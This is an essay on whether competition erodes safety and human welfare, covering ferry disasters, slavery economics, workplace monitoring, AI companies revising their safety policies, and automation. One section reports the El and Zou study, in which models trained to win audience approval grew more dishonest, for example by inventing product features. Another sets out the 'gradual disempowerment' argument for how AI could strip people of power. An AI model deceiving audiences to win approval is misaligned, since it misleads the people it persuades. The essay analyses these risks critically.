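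The company had a warning in 1983, when another of its ferries sailed with its doors open because the assistant bosun had fallen asleep, though no disaster followed. In 1985 one of the captains asked for lights on the bridge to show whether the doors were shut. Managers passed the request around with jokes, and one asked whether the company didn't already pay someone to do the job. Within days of the disaster, the company fitted such lights to the sister ships.

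The pump, the early departures and the small crew fit Rasmussen's model well. The lights fit less well, because they were cheap and would not have delayed anyone. Sheen found a "disease of sloppiness" throughout the company, which sounds more like Leibenstein's badly run firm than one that had cut every cost to survive. The investigation shows that safety margins had worn away, but it doesn't show how a ferry company without rivals would have behaved.

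### Whether competition causes the erosion

Rasmussen blames an "aggressive, competitive environment" for the Zeebrugge disaster, the chemical accidents at Bhopal and Flixborough, and Chernobyl, and says that court reports support him. But Chernobyl was a Soviet state power station, with no rival that could take its customers. Its staff were under pressure to finish a delayed test, and orders from above can create that kind of pressure, just as a market can. To find out what competition adds, researchers have to compare organizations that face more of it with those that face less.

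In a 2013 study, Victor Manuel Bennett and colleagues analyzed 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 US facilities. Facilities with more competitors nearby passed a larger share of cars. They were also more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed, which gave them a reason to be lenient. Drivers want their cars to pass, while the pollution from a car that should have failed harms mostly other people. Rules restricted what the facilities could charge, so leniency was one of the few ways to attract business.

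In a 1990 article, Nancy Rose found that among 35 large US airlines from 1957 to 1986, those with lower profits went on to have more accidents, especially the smaller carriers. This supports the idea that financial slack protects safety, but low profits can have many causes besides competition. Competition increased greatly after the United States stopped controlling fares and routes in 1978, but the rate of fatal airline accidents continued to fall. Better aircraft and government inspection may have more than offset any harm from competition.

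Jonathan Cohn and Malcolm Wardlaw found a similar link for workers in 2016. Injury rates rose when firms had more debt or ran short of cash, and fell when they had a windfall. Jensen proposed debt as a remedy for waste, but it also seems to cut some of the spending that prevents injuries. Cohn and Wardlaw also found that a firm's value falls substantially as injuries rise, which suggests that cutting safety spending often costs owners more than it saves them.

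Competition can also make an industry safer. In 2006 England began to let National Health Service patients choose their hospital, with a fixed price for each treatment. Martin Gaynor, Rodrigo Moreno-Serra and Carol Propper reported in 2013 that death rates then fell more where hospitals faced more competition, without extra spending. Propper and other colleagues had earlier found that competition increased deaths from heart attacks in the 1990s, when English hospitals could compete on price and the public had little information about death rates. Giuseppe Moscelli and colleagues found in 2021 that the 2006 reform made care worse for hip and knee replacements in hospitals with more rivals.

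These results make sense if competition pushes firms to provide what buyers want and can see. A patient choosing a hospital wants to survive, so published death rates give hospitals a reason to improve. The driver at the testing station wants the car to pass, and ferry passengers can see a late departure but not an open bow door. Rasmussen's drift is therefore most likely where safety is hard to see or mainly protects people other than the customer. Competition can speed up the drift, but it can also reverse it if buyers value safety and can tell which firms are safe.

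### AI developers and their own safety rules

Competition handles the largest risks from AI badly. A customer can quickly tell how well a model writes code, but not whether it would help a stranger make a biological weapon, and most of the victims would not be customers. If the pattern above holds, AI companies will probably find it hard to keep their precautions when rivals are close.

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to look for dangers in new models, down from months. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation. That could be true, and faster testing is not always worse. But one person who had tested the earlier model GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous capabilities were found only after two months.

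The same month, OpenAI published a new version of its *Preparedness Framework*, which sets out how it handles severe risks. OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

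These conditions would slow a race to the bottom but might not stop one. If every company had such a rule, the most careless developer would set the standard, and the others could stay just above it. The check on overall risk is also weaker than it looks, because each company can argue that its own model adds little to an existing danger.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, went further in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptably low. Even that version had a footnote that allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, provided that Anthropic acknowledged the risk and pressed the US government to regulate.

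Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do whatever happens from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says Anthropic "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide measures "unilaterally". The stated reason is a collective action problem. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the responsible developer would lose its chance to do safety research. It added that this had not happened yet but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

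In an appendix, Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model while it has a significant lead, or if all the competitors close to such a model have strong safety measures that Anthropic has yet to match. Neither promise covers a close race against careless rivals, which is the case Alexander worries about. Anthropic clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, but this does not commit it to pausing.

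In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons for the change besides competition. It wrote that tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that the risk was high either. Governments had moved slowly, and some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to build alone. A RAND report had found that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

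The same announcement contains some of the best evidence for unilateral commitments. Anthropic says its old policy pushed it to develop better filters against requests for help with weapons, at reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months, and several governments later began to require such documents. One company's promise can therefore change what others do, at least while the promise is fairly cheap to keep.

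Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers saw the revision as a broken promise, and that some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research group on AI policy, prefers that a company be honest about its constraints but worries that others will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Both concerns seem fair. A commitment is most valuable when it becomes hard to keep, and Anthropic gave this one up before the situation it feared had arrived.

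Some restraint remains under the new policy. It sets public but non-binding goals, and Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company finished one of them, a better internal method for finding ways around its safeguards, about three months early. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company was also moving more than 100 people from its model-building teams to safety and security work. Its shares, which had begun trading that month, rose by about 7% when the market opened.

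Anthropic delayed on its own and investors did not punish it that morning, which a strict version of Alexander's argument would not predict. But Anthropic had just sold shares to the public, so it had more slack than most companies, and six weeks is a short delay. The share price also measures what investors expect, and it will take much longer to see whether Anthropic loses ground to its rivals.

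In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that competition can improve safety through what he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. The companies compete for skilled employees much as the English hospitals competed for patients. This should work best for practices that outsiders can see and that don't cost much. Amodei accepts that the race to the bottom is also real, and that staying in front speeds up the whole field, though it gives Anthropic more influence. Nolan reports that some safety researchers who have broken with the company think it has brought the industry closer to AI that improves itself.

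Amodei's proposals give a rough idea of how much competition still matters. He suggests a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before any developer may use a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic, which he runs, will try a 14-day wait on its own, between about a sixth and a quarter as long.

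## Physical limits on exploitation

The second of Alexander's brakes is the physical limits past which cruelty no longer benefits the exploiter. A worker who gets no sleep slows down the next day, whereas a company that cuts its safety margins may go for years without an accident. In Alexander's example, a slave-owner who withholds food and sleep from his slaves cannot restore the lost output by whipping them, and eventually finds that they do the most work when they have enough to eat, enough sleep and a little time to relax.

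In a 2015 article, the economist John Pencavel found a limit of this kind in the records of British factories where women made munitions during the First World War. Their output rose in proportion to their hours up to about 49 hours a week. Beyond that, each extra hour added less, and a 70-hour week produced little more than a 56-hour week. Some employers had asked for the longer week anyway, which shows that employers can overshoot the limit, and even 56 hours of factory work a week is exhausting.

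### Rewards instead of force

Alexander also argues that owners can gain by treating slaves much better than survival requires. He relies on the economist John Moes, who argued in *The Economics of Slavery in the Ante Bellum South* (1960) that letting slaves buy their freedom usually paid owners better than force. A slave who will never be free has little reason to do more than avoid punishment. One who is saving for freedom works harder, and the owner collects part of the extra earnings as the price. Roman owners let slaves keep savings, or freed them on credit and set them up in business. Moes thought a slave could generally outbid any other buyer because he also valued his freedom for its own sake.

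He found cases in the American South too. Emanuel Quivers, a foreman at an ironworks in Richmond, earned $1.25 a day and within four years had bought freedom for himself, his wife and their four children. John McDonogh of Louisiana let his whole workforce buy their time in instalments, and about eighty of them sailed for Liberia in 1842. McDonogh wrote that the scheme had earned him enough to buy twice as many slaves as he had freed.

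Moes made an exception for places where owners could cheaply buy new slaves from outside. Suppose driving a slave harder earns the owner another $30 a year but cuts the slave's remaining working life from 20 years to 10. At 7% interest, spreading the purchase price over the shorter life costs the owner an extra 4.8% of that price a year. Overwork then pays if a replacement costs less than about $625. If a replacement costs $1,600, roughly the price of a prime field hand in 1860, overwork loses the owner $47 a year.

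Some owners reasoned this way. Hornbeck and Logan (2025), in *One Giant Leap*, quote a slaveholder who wrote in 1849 that farmers could once wear out one slave and buy another, but that prices had risen so much that they now had to make slaves last. Enslaved children had a low market price and died at very high rates. Alexander's physical limit therefore depends partly on price, because it protects people only to the extent that they are expensive to replace.

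Alexander says racist officials stopped Southern owners from using the more profitable system. Moes describes laws against freeing slaves but notes that people often got around them. He gives more weight to owners who disapproved of freeing slaves or never saw the profit in it. If he is right, those owners passed up money for decades and stayed in business, which they could hardly have done under the intense competition Alexander's argument assumes.

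### When pain works

*Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective* (Fenoaltea 1984) better explains who used force and who used rewards. In this model, work requires both effort and care, in proportions that vary with the job. The threat of pain produces a lot of effort as long as somebody is watching, but frightened people do delicate work badly, and resentful people may damage what they work with. Rewarded workers take more care and need less supervision, but the owner has to give them part of the proceeds.

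The choice between threats and rewards depends on the job. Suppose a worker produces $150 a year under threat and $100 when working for rewards that cost the owner $20.

| | Digging | Tending vines |
|---|---|---|
| Output under threat | $150 | $150 |
| Cost of supervision | $20 | $20 |
| Damage from fear and ill will | $5 | $60 |
| Owner's return from force | $125 | $70 |
| Owner's return from rewards | $80 | $80 |

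An owner who whips his diggers rewards his vine-dressers because they could damage valuable vines, even though he feels no kinder towards them. In Roman Italy, planting the vines that one slave tended cost about five times as much as buying the slave. On American plantations, by contrast, the property that a slave could easily damage was worth about a quarter of the slave's price. The Roman writer Columella advised against farming with chain gangs and recommended putting slaves in the infirmary even if they were faking illness. Much later, a foreman at a US arsenal complained that the more often managers punished his machinists for mistakes, the more terrified the machinists became, which made his own work harder.

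Fenoaltea also rebuts Moes's evidence from plantations. Moes cites two planters who let slaves buy their freedom, McDonogh and an unnamed planter who was almost certainly also McDonogh. McDonogh's slaves were skilled men who made bricks and built houses. He turned down $5,000 for one of them after setting the price of that man's freedom at $600, which looks more like philanthropy than business. In the 1850s, American owners freed about 6 slaves in every 10,000 each year. The enslaved population grew at about forty times that rate over the decades before the Civil War.

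### Whether Southern slavery was inefficient

In *Time on the Cross* (1974), the best-known case for the productivity of slavery, Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman estimated that slave farms in the South were 35% more efficient than family farms in the North. They attributed much of the difference to gangs that worked at a fast, steady pace. Gavin Wright objected that their figures came from the 1859 harvest, which was unusually good for cotton. Paul David and Peter Temin objected that the comparison ignored what slaves lost by having no choice about how they worked or lived.

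The two sides also disagreed about whipping. Fogel and Engerman calculated from one planter's diary that he whipped each field hand 0.7 times a year on average. Herbert Gutman replied that this meant a whipping on the plantation every four or five days. Seeing or hearing about a punishment can push people to work even if they never suffer it, so a low average does not mean force was unimportant.

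Most economic historians now agree that slavery was profitable for owners. In Hornbeck and Logan's figures for 1860, agricultural labour brought in about $60 a year per enslaved person, including children, compared with $40 per person on free Southern farms. Owners spent about $30 of the $60 on keeping each person and took the rest. But the harm to each enslaved person was greater than the $60 their labour brought in. It came to at least $100 a year, judging only by the extra pay that planters offered for gang labour after the war, and to $420 on a broader measure.

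Allen, Chen and Naidu (2025) model the 1860 economy in *The Economic Geography of American Slavery* and find that freeing everyone raises total output by 9.1%, because many former slaves leave Southern farms for manufacturing, services and the North. Hornbeck and Logan instead expect output to fall, since free people choose to work less hard. Owners lose their profits in both accounts. This matters most for Alexander's brake, because an owner has no reason to stop if the harm from cruelty falls on somebody else.

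After the war, planters offered freed people roughly two and a half times ordinary pay to return to gang labour, and most refused. This counts against the idea that rewards would have worked better than the whip in the cotton fields. It does not quite settle the matter, because Moes was comparing slaves who could hope to buy their freedom with slaves who could not, and people who are already free may not work as hard as either group.

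Alexander's claim that the Southern system was inefficient therefore holds for the economy as a whole, but his argument needs it to have been inefficient for owners. On cotton plantations, where most of the money was, force probably paid owners better than rewards. Moes's argument holds for ironworks, workshops and other skilled trades. Even if a race to the bottom among planters stopped short of starving the workforce, it could still leave people working in gangs under the whip.

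Cotton also shows how the limits can move. In *Biological Innovation and Productivity Growth in the Antebellum Cotton Economy* (2008), Olmstead and Rhode used records from 142 plantations to show that the average amount a slave picked per day quadrupled between 1801 and 1862. They attribute most of the rise to new varieties of cotton that were easier to pick. The historian Edward Baptist attributes it to increasingly intense coercion, a view he defends in *Correcting an Incorrect "Corrective"* (2015). Olmstead and Rhode replied in *Cotton, slavery, and the new history of capitalism* (2018), accusing him and two other historians of mishandling the evidence.

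The seeds are more likely to be the main cause, since fear alone could hardly have made pickers four times as fast on the same plant. But plants that were easier to pick did not necessarily make the day's work easier, because an owner could demand more cotton. Picking was very easy to supervise because overseers could weigh each person's cotton, and they punished those who fell short. Plantation records include about 700,000 daily entries for individual pickers.

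### Cheaper supervision

Alexander expects technology to remove the limits on cruelty one at a time. Food substitutes would deal with hunger, the stimulant modafinil with the need for sleep, GPS with runaways, and Valium with stress. In Fenoaltea's model, cheaper supervision would also lead owners to use force in new kinds of work. If electronic tracking cut the cost of watching a vine-dresser from $20 to $5, force would bring the owner $85 and rewards $80.

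Modern employers can rarely threaten anything worse than dismissal, but better monitoring makes that threat stronger. Suppose a worker gains $10 by slacking and has a 5% chance of being fired for it. To deter slacking, the job must be worth $200 more than the worker's next best option. If software raises the chance to 50%, the job needs to be worth only $20 more, so the employer could cut pay. In an OECD survey of managers published in February 2025, 90% of American firms already used at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers automatically, compared with 40% of Japanese firms.

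Monitoring raises output in some jobs. In a 2015 article, Lamar Pierce, Daniel Snow and Andrew McAfee studied 392 American restaurants that installed software to detect theft by staff. Theft fell and revenue rose by about 7%, mainly because existing staff changed their behavior. Waiters who could no longer steal had more reason to sell drinks and earn tips, so some of them may have made up the lost income. In Nairobi, Erin Kelley, Gregory Lane and David Schönholzer put trackers in minibuses and let a randomly chosen half of the owners see the data. Those owners' drivers worked harder and damaged the vehicles less, and profits rose.

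In other settings, the gains from monitoring disappear. Daniel Ravid and colleagues combined 94 samples of monitored workers in a 2023 review and found more stress but no evidence of better performance. Ethan Bernstein reported in 2012 that production lines in a Chinese phone factory made at least 10% more when a curtain hid them from managers. Workers had been concealing their own improvements to the process because explaining them to a supervisor was more trouble than following the official method. Fenoaltea's distinction applies here too, since software can count drinks sold or miles driven but is much worse at recognizing a good idea.

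The effect on safety depends on what employers do with the data. Since late 2017, most American long-distance truckers have had to use electronic logs, which make it hard to exceed the legal limit of 11 hours' driving in a shift. Alex Scott, Andrew Balthrop and Jason Miller found that drivers then obeyed the limit more often but had no fewer accidents. Drivers for small firms drove less safely, apparently speeding to cover the same distance in less time. In a 2017 trial by Jennifer Bell and colleagues, warning lights in the cab made little difference to risky driving, but lights combined with coaching from a supervisor reduced it.

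Amazon's warehouses come closest to what Alexander fears. The company tracks how fast its workers handle goods, and in December 2024 the staff of a US Senate committee reported that Amazon's own researchers had linked speed to injuries. Amazon disputes the report. Before the pandemic, according to the *New York Times*, the company was losing about 3% of its hourly workers a week, or roughly 150% a year. An employer can afford that only while replacements are cheap, and some slave-owners could afford to work people to death for the same reason. Free workers set a limit that slaves could not, because they can quit before their bodies give out. An internal Amazon memo from 2021, which the news site Recode published in 2022, warned that the company might run out of Americans to hire by 2024. Amazon has raised its pay several times since.

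Technology has also made a good deal of work less harsh. Rania Gihleb and colleagues found in 2022 that injuries fell in American workplaces more exposed to industrial robots, although deaths from drugs and alcohol rose in the surrounding areas. In a 2025 article, Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiron Ravindran compared Amazon warehouses with and without robots, and found 40% fewer severe injuries but 77% more minor ones in those with robots. The robots save workers from walking miles and lifting heavy loads, but the workers then stand in one place and repeat the same movement faster.

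### Limits that engineering can and cannot lift

Drugs have so far done less than Alexander expected. In a 2023 study, Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues tested modafinil, two other stimulants and a placebo on 40 healthy people, who had to solve hard puzzles about packing a bag with the most valuable items. On the drugs, people put in more effort, spending longer and making more moves, but their solutions were slightly worse.

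Software minds would remove more of the physical limit on exploitation. Copying them would remove the limits set by slow human reproduction and by fatigue. An employer could save a mind when it was well rested, run a copy until it tired, then delete it and start another. Hanson has described short-lived copies much like these. Supervision would cost almost nothing, since the employer could record everything the copy did and perhaps much of what it thought.

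Two limits would remain however good the engineering became. Every worker needs energy, and even an ideal computer at room temperature uses about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules to erase one bit. No signal travels faster than light, so a manager on Earth would wait between 6 and 44 minutes for an answer from Mars, and more than eight years for one from the nearest star. Distant workers would need rewards, or goals of their own that suited the employer, because nobody could correct them in time. (Such distances may also make defence cheaper than attack.)

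These limits guarantee very little kindness. A digital worker needs electricity, as a slave needs food, but only enough to keep it running. Hornbeck and Logan compare the old checks on overwork to those on overworking a machine or a mule, which might break down. An owner looks after a mule because of the work it does, and no longer has that reason once a tractor does the work instead.

At a 1944 demonstration in Mississippi, a mechanical cotton picker did the work of about fifty people and picked a bale for $5.26, compared with $39.41 by hand. By about 1970 machines picked nearly the whole American crop. They ended some of the most punishing work in the country. Southern landowners had used debt and vagrancy laws for decades to stop black workers from leaving, but once they had machines, they had little reason to care whether those workers stayed.

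## Markets and elections that reward satisfying people

Mississippi's landowners needed workers until the mechanical cotton picker arrived. An employer who needs workers and cannot force them to stay has to offer them something. Alexander's third brake, utility maximization, covers this and every other contest in which competitors must please the people whose labour, money or votes they want.

His example is a coffee plantation in Ethiopia that sells to Americans and is competing with other plantations to survive. The owner would sacrifice almost anything for a slight advantage. But Americans will stop buying the coffee if it gets too bad, and Ethiopians will stop picking it if the pay gets too low. Competition even pushes the owner to look for cheap ways to please both groups.

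Alexander thinks this balance is fragile and describes four ways to upset it. The plantations might discover a pesticide that increases the harvest but makes coffee drinkers ill without their knowing. A baby boom might leave five workers competing for each job. Somebody might invent a robot that picks coffee better and more cheaply than people do. Or a plantation might damage something that neither its customers nor its workers care about, such as the habitat of a rare bird, another tribe's burial ground or the climate.

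### What the first welfare theorem guarantees

The first welfare theorem is economists' precise version of the claim that competition serves people. Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu gave it its modern form in 1951. A market is in equilibrium when prices have adjusted until supply matches demand for every good. Under the theorem's conditions, such a market is Pareto efficient, which means that no rearrangement of goods and work could make anyone better off without making somebody else worse off.

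The theorem shares two conditions with perfect competition: no buyer or seller can influence prices, and everyone knows what they are buying. It also requires that people always want a little more of something, and that everything that affects them has a price, so nobody can harm a stranger for free.

To prove this, suppose some other arrangement would make one coffee drinker better off and nobody worse off. At market prices, what she gets in the new arrangement must cost more than she can afford, or she would have bought it already. What everyone else gets must cost at least as much as their income, or they could have bought it and had money left for something more. Together, the new arrangement costs more than everybody's total income. But total income equals the value of everything the economy supplies, and firms already produce the most valuable output they can at those prices, so the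 new arrangement is impossible.

The theorem does not cover how goods are distributed. Jeffrey Coles and Peter Hammond showed in 1995 that a market can be Pareto efficient even if some people in it starve, because feeding them would make somebody else worse off.

### Two broken conditions and two unlucky outcomes

The pesticide example violates the condition that buyers know what they are buying. Suppose the pesticide saves 20 cents on a pound of coffee and does $1 worth of harm to whoever drinks it. Informed drinkers would pay $1 less for treated coffee, so a plantation that sprayed would lose 80 cents a pound. If drinkers cannot tell the difference, the plantation gains 20 cents a pound. Once most plantations spray, competition lowers the price by 20 cents, which leaves drinkers 80 cents a pound worse off. A grower who still refuses to spray has costs 20 cents a pound above the price and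 goes out of business.

Harm to outsiders violates the condition that everything has a price. Clearing the bird's forest costs the plantation owner nothing, so the owner will do it to gain one cent a pound, however much other people care about the bird. The fish farmers who pollute their shared lake have the same problem, except that each bears a thousandth of the damage from their own pollution.

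The baby boom and the robot break none of the conditions, and the market may remain Pareto efficient throughout. When the baby boom leaves five applicants for each job, wages fall, and owners and drinkers gain what the pickers lose. The robot can do far more damage. If a picker earns $3 a day and a robot does the same work for $2, she can keep her job only by accepting less than $2. If the robot's cost later falls to 20 cents, she would have to work for less than that, which is not enough to feed her.

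Alexander treats all four as cases in which profit conflicts with human values, but they call for different remedies. A laboratory test or a ban on the pesticide can help both drinkers and honest growers. A tax on clearing forest makes owners take the bird into account. No similar measure will help the pickers, because there is no hidden waste to remove. Somebody has to give them part of the money the robot saves, and nobody has a market incentive to do so.

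### Elections

Alexander makes the same argument about democracy. He thinks shorter prison sentences would be good policy, but a politician who supports releasing prisoners takes a risk. If a released prisoner later kills a family, voters will hear about it, but few notice the years other prisoners served for no good purpose.

As with the pesticide, voters cannot easily see what they are getting. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found in 2009 that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparation. They estimated that each dollar spent on preparation prevented about $15 of later damage.

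Elections also leave out foreigners, children and future generations, who cannot vote. A party that needs only a majority can neglect people whose votes it is sure to win or lose.

Elections have no equivalent of the welfare theorem. The nearest result is the median voter theorem. If policies lie along a single line, such as from low taxes to high, and each voter prefers policies closer to their own favourite, then two parties that want only to win will both offer the middle voter's favourite. The outcome can be very wasteful, because a vote does not measure how much the voter cares. A proposal that gives 51 people $10 each and costs 49 others $100 each would pass, at a net loss of $4,390.

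But a great advantage of votes over money is that people with no job and no savings still have a vote. Grant Miller reported in 2008 that when American states gave women the vote, politicians quickly raised spending on public health, and child deaths fell by 8 to 15%.

### Whether markets make people less moral

The third brake protects only what customers, workers and voters want. If taking part in markets made people care less about others, the brake would protect less and less.

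In a 2001 article, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich and his colleagues looked for such an effect in 15 small societies around the world. They used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other can refuse, leaving both with nothing. The Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon, who traded little, offered 26% on average. The whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia, who depend on large crews working together, offered 58%. Offers were generally higher where people traded more or gained more from cooperation.

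A larger study in 2010 tested 2,148 people in 15 populations and measured market integration as the share of calories a household buys instead of producing. In one game, players decided how much to give to an anonymous stranger, and the average ranged from 26% to 47% across populations. When the share of food people bought was 20 percentage points higher, offers in the games were roughly 2 to 3 points higher. Members of world religions also offered more. The study compared existing societies, so fair dealing may have helped trade grow, and trade may also have encouraged fair dealing. But the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that markets generally make people selfish.

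In a 2013 experiment by Armin Falk and Nora Szech, people were more willing to let a mouse die for money when they traded in a market than when they decided alone. The mice were healthy surplus animals that the laboratory would have killed without the experiment, so refusing the money saved a mouse. Of the people who decided alone, 46% accepted €10 to let the mouse die. In the market version, a buyer and a seller bargained over how to split €20, and the mouse died if they reached a deal. In these pairs, 72% of sellers were willing to trade for €10 or less, and the figure rose to 76% in a market with seven buyers and nine sellers.

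However, the traders had several rounds to make a deal, while people who decided alone chose once. In a 2023 article, Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Yagiz Özdemir reproduced the gap between the two groups. It largely disappeared when people outside the market also made the choice repeatedly, so repetition seems to explain most of the apparent moral decline.

In the broadest test, also from 2023, Christoph Huber and colleagues invited research teams to design experiments on whether competition affects moral behaviour. They randomly chose 45 of the 95 designs they received and ran them with 18,123 people. On average, competition made behaviour worse by a little under a tenth of a standard deviation, which means that a randomly chosen competitor behaves worse than a randomly chosen non-competitor about 52% of the time. By a standard conversion, the gap Falk and Szech found was about seven times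 as large as this average effect. Results also varied between designs by more than chance would explain, which is a good reason not to rely on any single experiment, including Falk and Szech's.

Markets therefore seem to have little effect on people's morals in the short run. Alexander's argument does not depend on such an effect, because his garment maker may remain kind and still have to cut wages to survive, whereas none of these experiments drove the kind participants out of business.

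### Language models that compete for approval

Training a language model comes closer to selection, because it strengthens whatever behaviour won. In *Moloch's Bargain*, whose title alludes to Alexander's essay, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for Amazon products, campaign statements for real politicians and social media posts about news stories. For each product, politician or story, a model wrote competing versions, and another language model, playing 20 people with different biographies, picked the ones it preferred. El and Zou then trained the writing model on the winning versions. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments.

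They tested each model on 1,024 new cases per task and used a further language model to look for false or harmful content. These are the results for the second method:

| Task | Model | Contests won against its untrained version | False or misleading messages before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
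| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Dishonesty rose in every row but the last, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. One trained model praised a watch case's soft silicone, which the product description did not mention. Populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour also became more common.

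Some of these changes are very small, such as three or four extra misleading sales pitches out of 1,024. The larger percentages in the paper's abstract are relative increases, and for sales and elections they combine gains and harms from different models or training methods. The clearest change is that Qwen's false social media posts rose from about 17 to 49, but Llama's fell from about 80 to 57. When El and Zou described the audience by age, income and similar facts instead of biographies, misleading sales pitches and populism still increased on average. False election claims did not, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

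The gain in persuasiveness carried over to people, who preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%. But neither they nor the simulated customers received the product. As with the hidden pesticide, they knew only what the seller told them. A real buyer can return the watch case, write an angry review or complain to a regulator, and El and Zou accept that such reactions might reduce the dishonesty. Their result is a fair warning about markets in which nobody checks the seller's claims, but much weaker evidence about markets in which someone does.

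Rules can also limit this kind of competition. When El and Zou tried to train an OpenAI model on the election task, OpenAI's system rejected the job because of its political content. They found no comparable restriction on training models for sales or social media.

### When machines replace the workers

Hidden information and harm to outsiders are old problems, and societies have had some success with them. Alexander's robot threatens the brake itself, because it removes the need to please people at all. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that this could permanently deprive humanity of power even if AI improves slowly and no machine ever tries to take over. Their argument has six steps:

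1. Economies, states and cultures now serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People influence them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and also because these systems cannot run without human work and thought.
3. The less these systems need people, the weaker both kinds of influence become.
4. Where the systems already reward things that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
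5. The systems affect one another, so one that stops serving people can make the others worse.
6. If enough of them fail together, people can no longer command resources or influence events, and may be unable even to keep themselves alive.

The second step is a more general form of Alexander's third brake. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, and about 60% of national income goes to workers. People can buy coffee mainly because somebody pays them to work. States also need taxpayers, officials, and soldiers who will obey orders, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd.

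For the third step, Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which live on income from oil or similar sources and so can take less notice of their citizens. Competition gives firms and governments the motive to replace people. A firm that insists on human supervision may lose to one that lets AI decide, and a government may fear falling behind a rival that automates its army.

The fifth step is that using one system to repair another may only move the problem. If AI takes most jobs, the state could tax the machines and support everyone. This would move the problem from the economy to politics, because citizens would depend on the state for their income while the state no longer depended on them for its taxes.

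Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In the milder one, people grow richer but control a shrinking share of a vast economy. In the worse one, AI systems bid up the price of land, energy and materials until people cannot afford to live.

The least certain part of the argument is how far people's influence would fall. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has seen an economy that doesn't rely on human labour, so history offers only partial comparisons. People might also fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios contain only feedback that makes matters worse, and show a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He expects conflict, perhaps before the technology arrives, because people act on what they believe is coming. Just as a rumour that a bank will fail can make it fail, fear of AI could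 change what governments allow.

This is a good objection to treating the six steps as a forecast, but it does not show who would win the conflict. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to spend their growing wealth on shaping policy and public opinion. Opposition is likely to work best while employers and governments still need the people who oppose them.

### Jobs so far

Markets and elections still reward satisfying people. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) examined payroll records covering millions of American workers up to June 2026 and found no widespread loss of jobs. But among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed ones. Older workers showed no comparable gap. Employers had mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them,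 and the declines were concentrated where AI does the work instead of helping people do it.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call these patterns early indicators and do not claim to have shown that AI caused them. The gap narrows when they account for education and is wider in their payroll sample than in national surveys, and some of the trends began before generative AI.

Two other studies point to hiring. Kaymak's *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (2026) found that American unemployment has risen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, especially among the young. People in those occupations take longer to find new jobs but are not losing jobs any faster. *Generative AI* (2026), by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, reports that permanent hiring of young people in France fell more in exposed occupations. Firms that use AI intensively still employ about as many people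 in total as other firms.

By contrast, *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant rise in new graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026 relative to either older graduates or young people without degrees. These findings can all be true if graduates who miss out on exposed jobs mostly find other work.

In Alexander's plantation example, this looks more like the baby boom than the robot. More people are competing for certain jobs, and newcomers are affected first, but employers still have to attract workers.

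### Living on capital

People whom nobody would hire could still live on what they own. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel ask who could do this in a fully automated economy. They begin with Thomas Piketty's claim that wealth keeps concentrating because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think Piketty was wrong about the past. A hammer is worth little without someone to use it, so as the rich accumulated hammers, returns fell and wages rose. In a fully automated economy, robots would use the hammers, so accumulating more of them would no longer have this effect.

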